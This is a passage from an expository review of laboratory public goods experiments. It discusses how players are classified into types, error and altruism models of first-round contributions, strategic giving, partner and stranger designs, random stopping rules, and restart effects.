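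The makeup of a group is largely a matter of luck. If 20 percent of students are free riders, about 41 percent of random groups of four contain none, another 41 percent contain one, and 18 percent contain two or more. An experiment with only a few groups can therefore have an unusually high or low average contribution, even if its rules are the same as in other experiments.

### Sorting people by the course of the whole game

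Houser and Kurzban chose their types in advance and ignored the order of each student's choices. In a clustering analysis, an algorithm looks for sets of players whose contributions followed similar patterns over the rounds, and researchers interpret the sets afterwards.

In *Charting the Type Space*, Engel, Hausladen and Schubert (2022) applied this approach to 16,474 observations from earlier experiments. For each player, they gave the algorithm the player's own contribution and the average contribution of the other group members in each round. To choose the algorithm's settings, they first simulated games between five types of player that earlier researchers had proposed.

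Most of the resulting clusters contained only one type, but some mixed several. For example, in a group with three free riders, a conditional cooperator quickly stops giving, and so does a "hump-shaped" player, who gives more as the others give more, but only up to a point. The two would behave differently in a generous group, but in this one neither sees a high contribution. Even the best algorithm therefore cannot always identify people's types from what they do in a game.

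In the real data, Engel and colleagues found the expected types and also patterns that those types did not explain. They interpreted some of these patterns as strategic play or backward reasoning. The algorithm assigns every player to a cluster, so it does not directly count the people who fit none.

In a 2026 study, the same three researchers looked more closely at the unexplained patterns. They compared players using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two series to line up their main features. If one player stops contributing in round four and another in round eight, a round-by-round comparison makes them look very different for half of the game. Time warping lines up their sudden drops, so the two players count as similar.

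In their main analysis of 362 people who played ten rounds in groups of four, Hausladen and colleagues settled on six clusters. One cluster, persistent free riders, gave almost nothing throughout. Two clusters kept giving a lot, one in groups that also gave a lot and the other even when the rest of the group did not. People in a fourth cluster began by giving nearly their full endowment, then abruptly stopped giving at different points in the game. Those in a fifth also started high but gradually gave less, with most of their zero contributions near the end. People in the last cluster kept switching between high and low contributions.

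Hausladen and colleagues then tried to infer what the players in each cluster wanted. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards that would make a player's actions sensible. Their model allowed for more than one set of rewards and let a player switch between them from round to round. Two sets gave the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the model simple. After comparing these sets with the players' contributions, the researchers named them the cooperative and the defecting intention.

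Free riders and steady cooperators mostly kept to one intention. Players in the back-and-forth cluster, whom Hausladen and colleagues called Switchers, had about a 50 percent chance of changing intention each round. Across all the data, 628 players, or 21.4 percent, were Switchers. They made up 41 percent of players in the 7-round games, 34 percent in the 10-round games, 10 percent in the 20-round games and zero in the 30-round games. The researchers suggested that many people are undecided at first and settle on a course if they have enough time.

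That explanation is open to doubt because the length of the game changed together with the participants, group sizes and rules, any of which could have affected how steadily people played. Of the 628 Switchers, 456 came from the 7-round internet games with members of the general public in groups of up to 100. In the other games, Switchers made up only about 9 percent of players. Some of the 20-round games allowed players to punish one another.

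It is also unclear whether Switchers' intentions change. Someone who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to give a lot or a little would also switch half of the time. Switchers' contributions had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of their group, compared with 0.41 for the other players. Hausladen and colleagues interpreted the pattern as active experimentation, but people unsure how the payoffs worked might produce it too.

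Which type a person belongs to also depends on the classification method. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, clustered people's strategies and placed about 90 percent of them in four types. Bordt and Farbmacher (2019), in *Estimating Grouped Patterns of Heterogeneity in Repeated Public Goods Experiments*, instead estimated types from repeated play and found a large group who gave about as much as they expected others to give. Some of these people were free riders according to the usual classifications.

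Every player in the 2026 study was assigned to one of six clusters, but many fit badly. About 27 percent of the players were more similar to the members of another cluster than to those of their own. The Switchers and the gradual decliners were especially hard to separate from the rest. The choice of six clusters was partly a judgement, since five scored slightly better on the researchers' own measures. The six clusters accounted for 29.5 percent of the variation in how people played, and the rest was between people in the same cluster.

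## Why the first contributions lie near half

In the first round, students know the rules but have not yet seen anyone else's choice. Some may give because they expect others to, or because they hope to gain from it later. But economists have put most effort into separating two simpler explanations, that students like to help and that they make mistakes. These are hard to separate in the standard game because a selfish student should give nothing, which is the minimum, and so can only make a mistake by giving something, which looks like generosity.

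### Altruism and warm glow

Altruism means valuing what other people earn. Warm glow means valuing the act of giving, however much or little good it does. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, add a term for each to a player's earnings:

satisfaction = own earnings + a × (sum of the other players' earnings) + w × own contribution

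The number a is the weight a player puts on other people's money, which the economist Francis Edgeworth called the "coefficient of sympathy" in 1881. A student with an a of 0.1 values a dollar for someone else as much as ten cents for themselves. The number w is the pleasure a player gets from giving one token, measured in tokens.

In the Zurich game, contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three players 1.2 in total. Altruism therefore adds 1.2a to the value of giving a token, and warm glow adds w. A student with no warm glow gives everything if a is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. For a student with no altruism, the threshold is w = 0.6.

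Kindness of this sort could put the average near half only if about half of the students gave everything and the rest gave nothing. But in the data that Hausladen and colleagues pooled, 58 percent of people gave an amount in between in the first round.

The two motives imply different effects of group size. With the MPCR fixed, each token benefits more people in a larger group, so an altruist gives more. Someone who gives for the warm glow does not care how many people benefit.

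### What mistakes alone can do

Anderson and colleagues assumed that the more a mistake would reduce people's satisfaction, the less likely they are to make it. In their model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(satisfaction/μ), where μ measures how prone people are to error. People almost always make the best choice when μ is close to zero, and choose almost at random when it is very large. The "errors" can be slips, miscalculations, or passing tastes that the experimenter cannot observe.

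The linear game makes this easy to solve. The endowment and the other players' contributions add the same amount to a student's satisfaction whatever the student gives, so they cancel out of the probabilities. Only the net cost of giving a token remains:

c = 1 − m − a × m × (n − 1) − w

Here m is the MPCR and n the number of players. Dividing the net cost by the error parameter gives λ = c/μ. With an endowment of E tokens, the probability density of contributing g is then:

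f(g) = λ × exp(−λg) / (1 − exp(−λE)), for g between 0 and E

This is a truncated exponential distribution, a curve that falls steadily from zero and stops at the full endowment. Its mean is:

average contribution = 1/λ − E/(exp(λE) − 1)

As long as giving has a net cost, the curve slopes downwards. A contribution of 8 tokens out of 20 is more likely than one of 12, and the same is true of any pair equally far below and above 10, so the average must be below half. As μ grows, the curve flattens and the average approaches half but stays below it. Without altruism or warm glow, giving has a net cost whenever the MPCR is below 1.

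With 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, giving 10 tokens costs a selfish student 6 and giving all 20 costs 12. If μ is 6, the student is 37 percent as likely to give 10 tokens as to give nothing, and 14 percent as likely to give 20. The average comes to 6.9 tokens. The table shows how the average changes with the size of the errors and with warm glow:

| Error (μ) | No warm glow | Warm glow of 0.4 | Warm glow of 0.8 |
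|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

With a warm glow of 0.4, a student who never errs still gives nothing, because each token given brings a net loss of 0.2. But the warm glow makes the loss from giving by mistake smaller, so students who do err give more on average. With a warm glow of 0.8, the best choice is to give everything, and mistakes pull the average down towards half.

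Mistakes alone could therefore produce the average of 49 percent that Burton-Chellew and West found across 237 games only if students chose almost at random. In this example, μ would have to be about 100, which would make a student 89 percent as likely to give away all 20 tokens as to keep them, even though giving them away costs the student 12 tokens.

The spread of first choices fits even less well. If everyone were selfish and equally prone to error, fewer people would give nearly everything than nearly nothing. In the pooled data, twice as many gave at least nine-tenths of their endowment as gave a tenth or less. Isaac, Walker and Thomas's students also started at 60 percent when the MPCR was 0.75, although selfish people making errors should average less than half.

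Anderson and colleagues attributed contributions to altruism as well as errors. They fitted the model to data from Isaac and Walker's experiments on group size and from the later groups of 40 that played for cash. They estimated an altruism weight of 0.067 and an error parameter of 2.6 cents, both statistically significant. Adding warm glow did not improve the fit.

The altruism estimate depends heavily on group size. At an MPCR of 0.3, contributions in these data rose from 6 percent in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of 40. With an altruism weight of 0.067, giving becomes worthwhile in groups of more than about 35, so the model correctly predicts contributions above half in the groups of 40. But when Anderson and colleagues used only the games with an MPCR of 0.75, they found no altruism.

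These estimates also come from the last five rounds of each game, when Anderson and colleagues expected behaviour to have settled. They treated the widely spread first-round choices as a starting point from which contributions move towards the model's prediction.

### Changing the value of a token

If students sometimes gain by giving, they can err by giving too little as well as too much, as in Palfrey and Prisbrey's game with changing token values. Before each decision, every student privately learned the new value of a kept token, a random number from 1 to 20. A contributed token was worth the same amount to all four group members, either 3, 6, 10 or 15, depending on the session and its stage.

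A selfish student contributes a token only when keeping it would earn them less than contributing it. A student who is altruistic or gets a warm glow from giving also contributes some tokens that would earn them slightly more if kept. Palfrey and Prisbrey observed each student's decisions at many different token values, so they could estimate the value at which the student switched between contributing and keeping, which they called the cutpoint. They counted choices on the wrong side of a student's own cutpoint as errors.

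Students without experience were equally likely to give or keep a token when keeping it earned them 1.64 times as much as giving it. For experienced students, the ratio was 1.40. In the standard game, these ratios correspond to marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.61 and 0.71, so at an MPCR of 0.4 a typical student would be more likely to keep a token than to give it.

Some choices were hard to explain by any motive. Students kept their token in 4 percent of the decisions where contributing it would have earned them more. When a contributed token returned 3 to each of the four members, contributing a token worth more than 12 to its holder reduced the group's total earnings. Inexperienced students occasionally did this, but experienced students did it only once in 129 opportunities.

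The published version of the study, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), reported a warm glow that was statistically significant but small on average and varied from person to person. It rejected altruism. According to Anderson and colleagues, the estimated warm glow was 2.2 units on average and 1.6 for experienced students, on a scale where a kept token was worth 1 to 20. A typical student would therefore give up a token if the loss was no more than about two units.

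In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996), Palfrey and Prisbrey repeated the exercise with 48 first-year economics students in Barcelona and found even less kindness. The cutpoint that best described the whole group was exactly the selfish one. Some students gave when it cost them money, but about as many kept tokens when giving would have paid. Most of these students were only slightly off the selfish cutpoint.

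Palfrey and Prisbrey then discarded every decision in which students earned more by giving than by keeping, leaving only decisions like those in the standard game. The same students now seemed generous, with contributions about as high as in earlier experiments. The discarded decisions included the times students had kept by mistake, which had balanced the times they gave by mistake and looked generous.

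This shows that errors can look like kindness, but not that they do so to the same extent when the payoffs never change. Palfrey and Prisbrey also ran a session at Caltech in which keeping a token always paid a student 3.33 times as much as contributing it, equivalent to an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions started high then fell, much as they had for Isaac and Walker. Students hardly ever gave when the same ratio came up by chance in the changing game, and Palfrey and Prisbrey could not explain the difference. If having to reconsider the payoffs makes students more careful, the changing game would underestimate their errors in the first round of the standard game.

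### Separating the giver's cost from other people's gain

Raising the MPCR makes giving cheaper and more useful to the other group members. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated these two effects by paying the giver one amount for each contributed token and every other member a different amount.

Thirty-two undergraduates in South Carolina and Virginia divided 25 tokens in each of ten situations, all on the same handout. A kept token was always worth 5 cents. The students made all ten choices before learning anything about anyone else's, and a throw of a ten-sided die then decided which one counted. None had been in a public goods experiment before, so their choices are a good guide to how people give before they have any experience.

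| Players in group | Giver's return per token (cents) | Return to each other player (cents) | Average contribution (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 14.3 |

The giver's own cost had the strongest effect. In groups of four where each other player received 2 cents per token, contributions more than doubled when the cost of giving a token fell from 3 cents to 1. Students also gave more when others gained more. In pairs, with the cost fixed at 1 cent, they gave 6.7 tokens when the other person received 2 cents per token and 14.5 when the other person received 12 cents. Warm glow cannot explain that increase, because the act of giving and its cost were the same.

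Goeree and colleagues used the same error model as Anderson and colleagues and estimated an altruism weight of 0.10, which means a typical student would pay up to 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Warm glow alone fitted the choices less well, and it was not significant once the model included altruism.

Errors account for most of the giving in the model. When both returns were 4 cents in a group of four, the model predicts 13.1 tokens. Without altruism, but with the same estimated error, it still predicts 9.6. When both returns were 2 cents, it predicts 6.4 tokens with altruism and 5.4 without.

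Simple altruism also doesn't explain one pattern in the table. Students gave 14.5 tokens when 12 cents went to one person, but only 10.6 when three people got 4 cents each, so they apparently cared about more than the total benefit to others. Goeree and colleagues fitted the data slightly better with a model in which the value of another dollar depends on how much each side already has.

Goeree and colleagues estimated a separate altruism weight for each student, and the weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Most of the positive weights were statistically significant, but only one of the negative ones was. Three students never gave anything.

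Palfrey and Prisbrey's warm-glow explanation and Goeree and colleagues' altruism explanation may be more similar than they sound. Anderson and colleagues, whose own estimates also favoured altruism, compared the choices each explanation predicts in Palfrey and Prisbrey's game. A student with a warm glow of 2.2 contributes a token if doing so costs at most 2.2 units. A student with Anderson and colleagues' altruism weight contributes a token if it is worth at most 20 percent more than its return. The two rules clearly disagree for only three combinations of values. Palfrey and Prisbrey also kept every group at four people, so they had little chance to see whether students gave more when more people benefited.

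Ashley and colleagues reanalysed two standard experiments and found little support for either motive. They found more support for inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than other people, but they inferred it from students' reactions to one another during the game, and these cannot affect a first contribution. When Goeree and colleagues fitted a model of inequality aversion to choices that students made without feedback, they found that students preferred people who were ahead of them to earn more, which is the opposite of envy.

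The ten situations also show that contributions need not start near half. With four players and both returns at 2 cents, the MPCR was 0.4, as in Zurich, yet students contributed only 20 percent. The average across all ten situations was 42 percent. Seeing situations where giving cost little next to others where it cost more may have made the cost more obvious than it is in an ordinary first round.

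### When the selfish choice is not zero

Experimenters can also let students err in both directions by making the most profitable contribution fall between nothing and everything. Giving less than that amount reduces both the student's own earnings and those of the rest of the group, so neither selfishness nor kindness can explain it.

In a 1996 experiment, Claudia Keser made each further token that a player kept worth less than the one before. With 20 tokens, a player earned the most by contributing 7, whatever the others did. Participants contributed more than that on average, and still gave 8.9 in the last five of 25 rounds. Keser argued that errors could not explain the excess, because mistakes in both directions should cancel out.

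Anderson and colleagues disagreed. A player whose best selfish choice is 7 of 20 tokens can give up to 13 too many but at most 7 too few, so random mistakes raise the average contribution. Their model predicts that the average will lie between the best selfish choice and half the endowment. Altruism could also explain why players give too much, but not why they give too little, so the strongest evidence comes from games in which the best selfish choice is above half. When Isaac and Walker set the selfish equilibrium at about 19, 50 and 80 percent of the endowment, contributions were above the equilibrium in the lowest case, close to it in the middle one and below it in the highest.

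However, some of these errors may have occurred because the payoffs were hard to understand. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, noted that most such games used curved payoff functions, so contributing slightly more or less than the best amount barely reduced earnings. Participants typically chose the equilibrium contribution no more than a third of the time. Average contributions were often around half, wherever the equilibrium lay.

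Menietti and colleagues instead used payoffs made of straight segments, so the return on another token changed only at a stated point. In groups of four, with 10 tokens per player, they compared games where a selfish player did best by giving 3 tokens with games where a selfish player did best by giving 7. In both, the group earned the most if everyone gave 9.

When the best selfish choice was to contribute 3, the average contribution started at about half and declined, as in the standard game. When it was 7, the median contribution was 7 from the first round, so students were not simply picking the middle. But only about a third of them made the best selfish choice in the first round of either game, and when that choice was 7, 24 percent of all contributions were below it.

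In similar games with two players, where the best choice was 3, 66 percent of players chose it straight away and the median never moved from it. These games show that students make mistakes and that clearer payoffs can reduce them. The standard game has different payoffs, which students may find easier or harder to follow, so these results don't establish how many of its first contributions are mistakes.

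Decision times offer another clue. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, compared fast and slow decisions in the four-player games above. Fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the best selfish choice was 3, but less when it was 7. They concluded that people who decide quickly pay little attention to incentives and make more mistakes, whereas earlier researchers, who had found that fast deciders give more, had concluded that generosity comes naturally. On average, fast deciders' mistakes fall near the middle of the range, where first contributions lie in the standard game.

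### When giving everything pays

If the MPCR is above 1, selfish students and altruists should both give everything. Burton-Chellew and West collected ten such games, with 255 players, and found that contributions began at an average of 66 percent.

Burton-Chellew and West read this as a sign of confusion or spite. The error model also fits, since it predicts an average between half and the full endowment. Spite is possible because each token given benefits every other player more than the giver. With an MPCR of 1.6, the giver gains 0.6 and every other player gains 1.6, so a student who wants to earn more than the others might hold back.

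Other experiments give different estimates of how common this is. In a Japanese experiment by Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Toru Yamaguchi, students contributed only 58 percent when giving paid. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's changing game, students gave in 96 percent of such decisions. Saijo and Yamaguchi used groups of seven and allowed only 20 seconds for each choice, but Palfrey and Prisbrey did not think they could satisfactorily explain so large a gap.

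Some students hold back tokens even when giving pays. This does not prove that students who give in the standard game are confused, since a student can misjudge the payoffs and still be kind, but it does limit how much of that giving random error can explain. Suppose students have 20 tokens and the MPCR is 1.6, the highest in Burton-Chellew and West's collection. Each token given then earns the student 0.6 tokens, the same amount it costs in a standard game with an MPCR of 0.4. If students made only random errors, they would give the same share in the standard game as they keep in this one, so a start of 66 percent here would imply a start of 34 percent there. The usual start in the standard game is about 15 points higher than that.

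In this example, the error model can produce both 49 and 66 percent if μ is about 11 and each token given brings a warm glow worth 0.53 tokens. That is much more than the 0.12 tokens that Goeree and colleagues' altruism weight of 0.10 would add to the value of giving one token in the Zurich game. Either students are much kinder in an ordinary first round than they were in Goeree and colleagues' experiment, or some of them give for other reasons, such as hoping to gain in later rounds or wrongly believing that giving raises their earnings in the same round. The second possibility would also help explain why, as Burton-Chellew and West point out, people contribute similar amounts when they play with computers.

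## Whether students give in order to gain later

A student who gives a token in the Zurich game loses 0.6. In a fixed group, a selfish student can recover that loss in later rounds if giving the token leads the other three members to give at least 1.5 more tokens in total, since each of those tokens returns 0.4 to the student.

### When imitating a cooperator pays

Suppose the other three are matchers, who give whatever the rest of their group gave on average in the previous round. If the selfish student gives one extra token, each matcher gives a third of a token more in the next round, or one token in total. The round after, each matcher responds to the extra giving of the other two, and together they give another two-thirds of a token. The matchers have then given 1.67 extra tokens, more than the student needs to profit from giving one. Giving therefore pays as long as at least two more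 rounds follow, so in a ten-round game the student earns the most by giving everything in rounds one to eight and nothing in rounds nine and ten.

If the matchers start by giving 10 tokens each, the student earns about 301 tokens over the whole game this way, compared with about 285 by giving everything in all ten rounds and about 235 by never giving.

Backward induction fails here because some students match what others give instead of acting selfishly. What they give in round ten, the last round, depends on what they saw in round nine, so a selfish player's contribution in round nine can still influence the last round.

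In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a selfish player can gain by cooperating even without being sure that the other player is a reciprocator, someone who cooperates as long as the other player does. They studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player thinks the other might be a reciprocator. A selfish player who defects early reveals that they are selfish and ends the cooperation, while one who cooperates leaves the other player unsure. Two selfish players can therefore both pose as reciprocators until too few rounds remain for them to gain by it. Andreoni applied the argument to public goods, where it implies that students who fully understand free riding may give in early rounds to hide that they understand it.

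Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, showed that selfish players may give even when everybody knows who is selfish. In their model, reciprocators respond to a contribution whatever the motive behind it. A token given early can influence more rounds than one given late, so selfish players have less reason to give as the game goes on. Reciprocators foresee this and also reduce their contributions, but they keep giving for at least as many rounds as the selfish players do.

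The model produces a steady decline only under strong assumptions about reciprocators. In the example with matchers, the group's average rises from 12.5 tokens in round one to 19.6 in round eight, then falls to 9.8 in round ten. Ambrus and Pathak rule out the rise by assuming that reciprocators never give more in response to someone whose contributions are level or falling. Their model also fails if people refuse to reward giving that they know is selfishly motivated. They acknowledge evidence that motives matter to people, but point to an experiment in which people returned some money even to partners who had been forced to trust them.

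In *Inducing a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Public Goods Games*, the experimenters tried to create the necessary suspicion by telling some participants that their group might include automata playing "grim trigger", a strategy of cooperating until someone fails to and then never cooperating again. Most participants then followed that strategy themselves, and contributions were higher than in the ordinary game. Four of the nine groups cooperated fully almost until the last round. People can evidently play this way when the strategy is described to them, but participants in ordinary experiments don't get that description.

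### Partners do not reliably give more

If students give in order to influence their group, partners should give more than strangers early in the game. The gap should close by round ten, when neither has anything left to gain. Andreoni tested this with 30 partners and 40 strangers and found nearly the reverse:

| Round | Partners' average contribution | Strangers' average contribution | Partners giving nothing | Strangers giving nothing |
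|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 51% | 17% | 15% |
| 3 | 43% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 37% | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| 8 | 22% | 39% | 40% | 25% |
| 9 | 27% | 28% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 12% | 24% | 70% | 43% |

Strangers gave more than partners in every round, averaging 41 percent of their tokens while partners averaged 33 percent. Nine of the 30 partners still gave in round ten, and those nine contributed an average of 19 of their 50 tokens. Five of them had given nothing in some earlier round, so they had already tried free riding.

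Andreoni concluded that strategic play could not explain the contributions. The difference between partners and strangers was statistically significant, but the test treated all 700 decisions as independent, even though partners influence the rest of their group and strangers can influence anyone in their session. The experiment in effect compared six separate groups of partners with two sessions of strangers, so which condition contributed more could easily have come out differently.

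In the closest replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996), partners did give significantly more than strangers. The experiment used groups of four instead of five and the same MPCR of 0.5, with 24 partners in six groups and two sessions of 12 strangers. Croson considered the results compatible with strategic play.

Andreoni and Croson later reviewed 13 comparisons, some of them from the same study in different countries. Partners gave more in five, strangers gave more in four, and there was no difference in the other four. Zelmer's meta-analysis, however, found higher contributions when groups stayed together, so staying together may raise contributions slightly, an effect that individual experiments are too small to detect reliably.

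Andreoni and Croson thought strangers might simply be less predictable. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's Barcelona experiment, half of the students were partners and half were strangers. The two groups had the same typical cutpoint between keeping and giving a token, but the strangers departed from theirs more often. If strangers' choices are noisier, either group could give more in a small experiment by chance.

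Even a precise comparison of partners and strangers would not isolate strategic giving, because keeping a group together also changes what its members learn about one another. Andreoni suggested that partners might revise their expectations faster than strangers after a disappointing round, because partners know they will face the same people again, while strangers can hope for better ones. This could lower partners' contributions while strategic giving raises them.

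The first round gives clearer evidence, because Andreoni's strangers started at 51 percent, slightly above the partners, even though strangers have little to gain from impressing their group. Strategic giving is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that contributions start near half. The decline does not depend on strategic giving either, since contributions also fell among the strangers and in all six of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, where the groups changed every round.

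### Rounds played and rounds remaining

The decline in contributions should depend on how many rounds students have played if they are learning or losing patience, and on how many rounds are left if they give to influence later rounds. A ten-round game cannot separate these explanations because each round played also leaves one fewer to play.

Isaac, Walker and Williams varied the length of the game, up to 60 rounds. According to Ambrus and Pathak, contributions lasted longer and were higher overall in the longer games, as one would expect if students look ahead to the end.

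In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) made a closer comparison, using 180 undergraduates at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. The students played in fixed groups of four with five tokens a round, each worth $1 if kept and 50 cents to every member if contributed. A third of the students knew the game would last six rounds, and another third knew it would last eleven. For the rest, the experimenters threw a die after each round and stopped the game if it showed a six. Such a game lasts six rounds on average.

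The table gives the average number of tokens contributed, out of five:

| Round | Six-round game | Eleven-round game | Random ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| 9 | – | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| 10 | – | 1.05 | 2.69 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

In round six of the two games of known length, students with five rounds left gave almost twice as much as students in their last round. Both groups had played the same number of rounds, so how much students give clearly depends on how many rounds remain.

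The number of rounds already played also seems to affect giving. Over the last three rounds, students in the six-round game gave an average of 1.89 tokens, while those in the eleven-round game, who had played five more rounds, gave 0.98. Both groups had the same number of rounds left, so the prospect of later gains cannot explain the difference.

When the game ends at random, students can't reason backwards from a known last round, and full cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose everyone gives everything but will stop for good as soon as anyone holds back. A student who holds back gains 50 cents immediately for each token kept, but if the game continues, earns $1 per token in each later round instead of $2. The chance of another round is five in six, so the expected loss in the next round alone is 83 cents per token, which is more than the immediate gain.

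Students in the games of random length contributed more overall than those in the two fixed-length games, 2.72 tokens compared with 2.07. Their contributions did not decline steadily, but stayed near half of the full contribution and never approached full cooperation. Only five of the 15 groups reached round six and three reached round eleven, so the later averages are imprecise. However, the groups that lasted longest had not contributed more at the start, so it is unlikely that the dice happened to end the less cooperative groups' games earlier.

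In the fixed-length games, students gave more after the rest of their group had given more, but Anderson and colleagues found no significant response of this kind in the random games. This fits the strategic explanation badly, because if students in the random games were giving for fear that others would retaliate, one would expect to see some retaliation.

Anderson and colleagues also compared their results with two earlier experiments. Tan and Wei had students play ten-round games and games with a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Lugovskyy and co-authors used five-round games and games with an 80 percent chance of continuing. Neither team found a significant difference in overall contributions between the two kinds of game, though Tan and Wei saw a steep drop near the end only when students knew when the game would end. Not knowing this therefore seems to prevent the late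 drop more reliably than it raises cooperation in general.

### Experienced players and selfish players

Andreoni and Croson suggested that people have to learn the value of a reputation. In other games, players built reputations only after playing several complete finite games. Students in a single ten-round game may not have had the chance to learn this.

Ambrus and Pathak gave their participants, many of them university students in the Boston area, much more practice. In two of their sessions, people played six ten-round games with the Zurich payoffs. After each game, a group had a 25 percent chance of staying together for another ten rounds. In one session, the 24 people who stayed together midway through gave an average of 13.9 tokens in the first round of the new game and 14.9 in the fifth, but only 5.5 in the eighth and almost nothing in the tenth. This resembles the late collapse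 in the example with matchers more than the gradual decline among newcomers. In the other session, the 12 people who stayed together midway through started at 8.4 tokens, and their contributions fell more gradually.

In that second session, Ambrus and Pathak also asked participants to predict what the others would give. Eleven of the 16 experienced players whose forecasts they analysed expected contributions of zero in the last round. Even so, all eleven gave in the first round, contributing more than half of their tokens on average.

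Early giving is profitable only if it leads the others to give enough more later. When one person gave an extra token in the first round of a restarted game, the other three together gave an estimated 0.73 tokens more in the second. This returned 0.29 tokens to the giver, about half of the 0.6 that the contribution cost. Ambrus and Pathak acknowledged that this response was too small on its own, and assumed that later rounds would make up the rest. The estimate may also be too high, because the players had already played ten rounds together, and that shared history may have led them to give similar amounts. In newly formed, randomly assigned groups, the response was only 0.31 tokens.

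In two further sessions, Ambrus and Pathak identified selfish people beforehand. Participants first played a gift-exchange game in pairs, in which one person sent tokens and the other decided how many to send in return. The experimenters doubled whatever either person sent. In each session, they labelled the eight people who returned the least as selfish and the eight who returned the most as reciprocal. On average, the selfish players returned nothing and the reciprocal players returned about as much as they had received.

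After two practice games, Ambrus and Pathak put these people into groups of either three reciprocal players and one selfish player or one reciprocal player and three selfish players. Everybody saw how the other members of their group had responded in the gift-exchange game. Selfish players gave an average of 7.2 tokens out of 20 when the other three were reciprocal, but 4.8 when two of the other three were selfish. On average, selfish players made their last contribution around round five and reciprocal players around round seven.

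This is some of the best evidence that selfish people give strategically. The participants Ambrus and Pathak classed as selfish had returned nothing in a game where they had nothing more to gain from their partner, but they gave about a third of their tokens to a group that was likely to respond. However, Ambrus and Pathak judged each person from at most three responses, and some of those they classed as selfish may have been following the example of a generous group.

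### What happens when the game restarts

In the second half of his experiment, Andreoni surprised the students, 15 partners and 20 strangers, with a restart after round ten. He told them they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds under the same rules, but his budget ran out after three of those rounds.

The partners' average contribution in round eleven was only 0.2 tokens below its level in round one, and six of the 15 gave the same amount in both rounds. Their contributions in the next two rounds were also close to those in rounds two and three. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but fell to 5.3 by round thirteen. Croson also found a much larger restart effect among partners than among strangers.

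Simple learning cannot explain this kind of jump. Someone who gives less because they have learned that each contributed token loses money still knows this after the restart is announced, and the announcement doesn't change the payoffs. Andreoni pointed out that students might have learned to free ride in a single round without having learned to reason backwards from round twenty. But practice does not remove the jump. In one of Ambrus and Pathak's sessions, 16 people who had already played at least four full games all gave nothing in the last round before a restart, then gave an average of 10.9 tokens in the first round after it.

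Strategic players should contribute more after the restart, because it increases the number of future rounds from none to nine and makes influencing the group worthwhile again. Strategic giving also explains why partners react more strongly than strangers, whose groups will change anyway. It does not explain the brief rise in strangers' contributions.

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, tested this interpretation by changing what participants could achieve by giving. When contributions were invisible, so that nobody could influence the other members by giving more, the restart effect disappeared. Burton-Chellew attributed this to self-interested strategy. The effect still occurred when participants knew they were playing with computers programmed to replicate human decisions, which he attributed to confusion about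 the payoffs. He concluded that altruism was not needed to explain the restart effect.

The results from the version in which nobody could see contributions are strong evidence against any simple taste for giving. Contributions still helped the other members, so a student who gave out of altruism or for the warm glow should have been as willing to start giving again as when contributions were visible.

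It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation, because conditional cooperators give according to what they expect from others, and the announcement signals that everyone may be about to try again. *Not just like starting over* (Brandts, Rott and Solà, 2015) notes that the start of a new week or season can create a similar sense of a new beginning, and *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* reports that contributions also rise when borrowing groups begin a new loan. If nobody can see what anyone else gives, a conditional cooperator has little reason to expect the others to try again and no way to encourage them, which could also make the jump disappear.

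The result with computers is harder to explain by conditional cooperation, since computers do not benefit from anyone's generosity. Students may follow a social habit even when it makes no sense. Andreoni had suggested that people might bring a rule of thumb for such situations into the laboratory and return to it at the restart. Alternatively, participants may have expected computers that replicated human decisions to respond to them as people would, and so could have given in order to make money.

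The strategic explanation still requires students to believe that some others are conditional cooperators. Giving after a restart is profitable only if some other members respond by giving more, so a selfish student who understands the game has no reason to try it without that belief.

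## Conditional cooperation and how it is measured

Conditional cooperators, who give more when others do or when they expect others to, are hard to identify in an ordinary repeated game. A student whose contributions rise with the group's may want to do their share or to keep the others generous. Asking students what they expect others to give doesn't solve this problem, because someone who has already decided to give a lot may assume that everyone else will too.

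Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided both problems by having students play only once and fill in a table. They adapted the economist Reinhard Selten's 1967 strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in each situation they might face.

### The table of 21 choices

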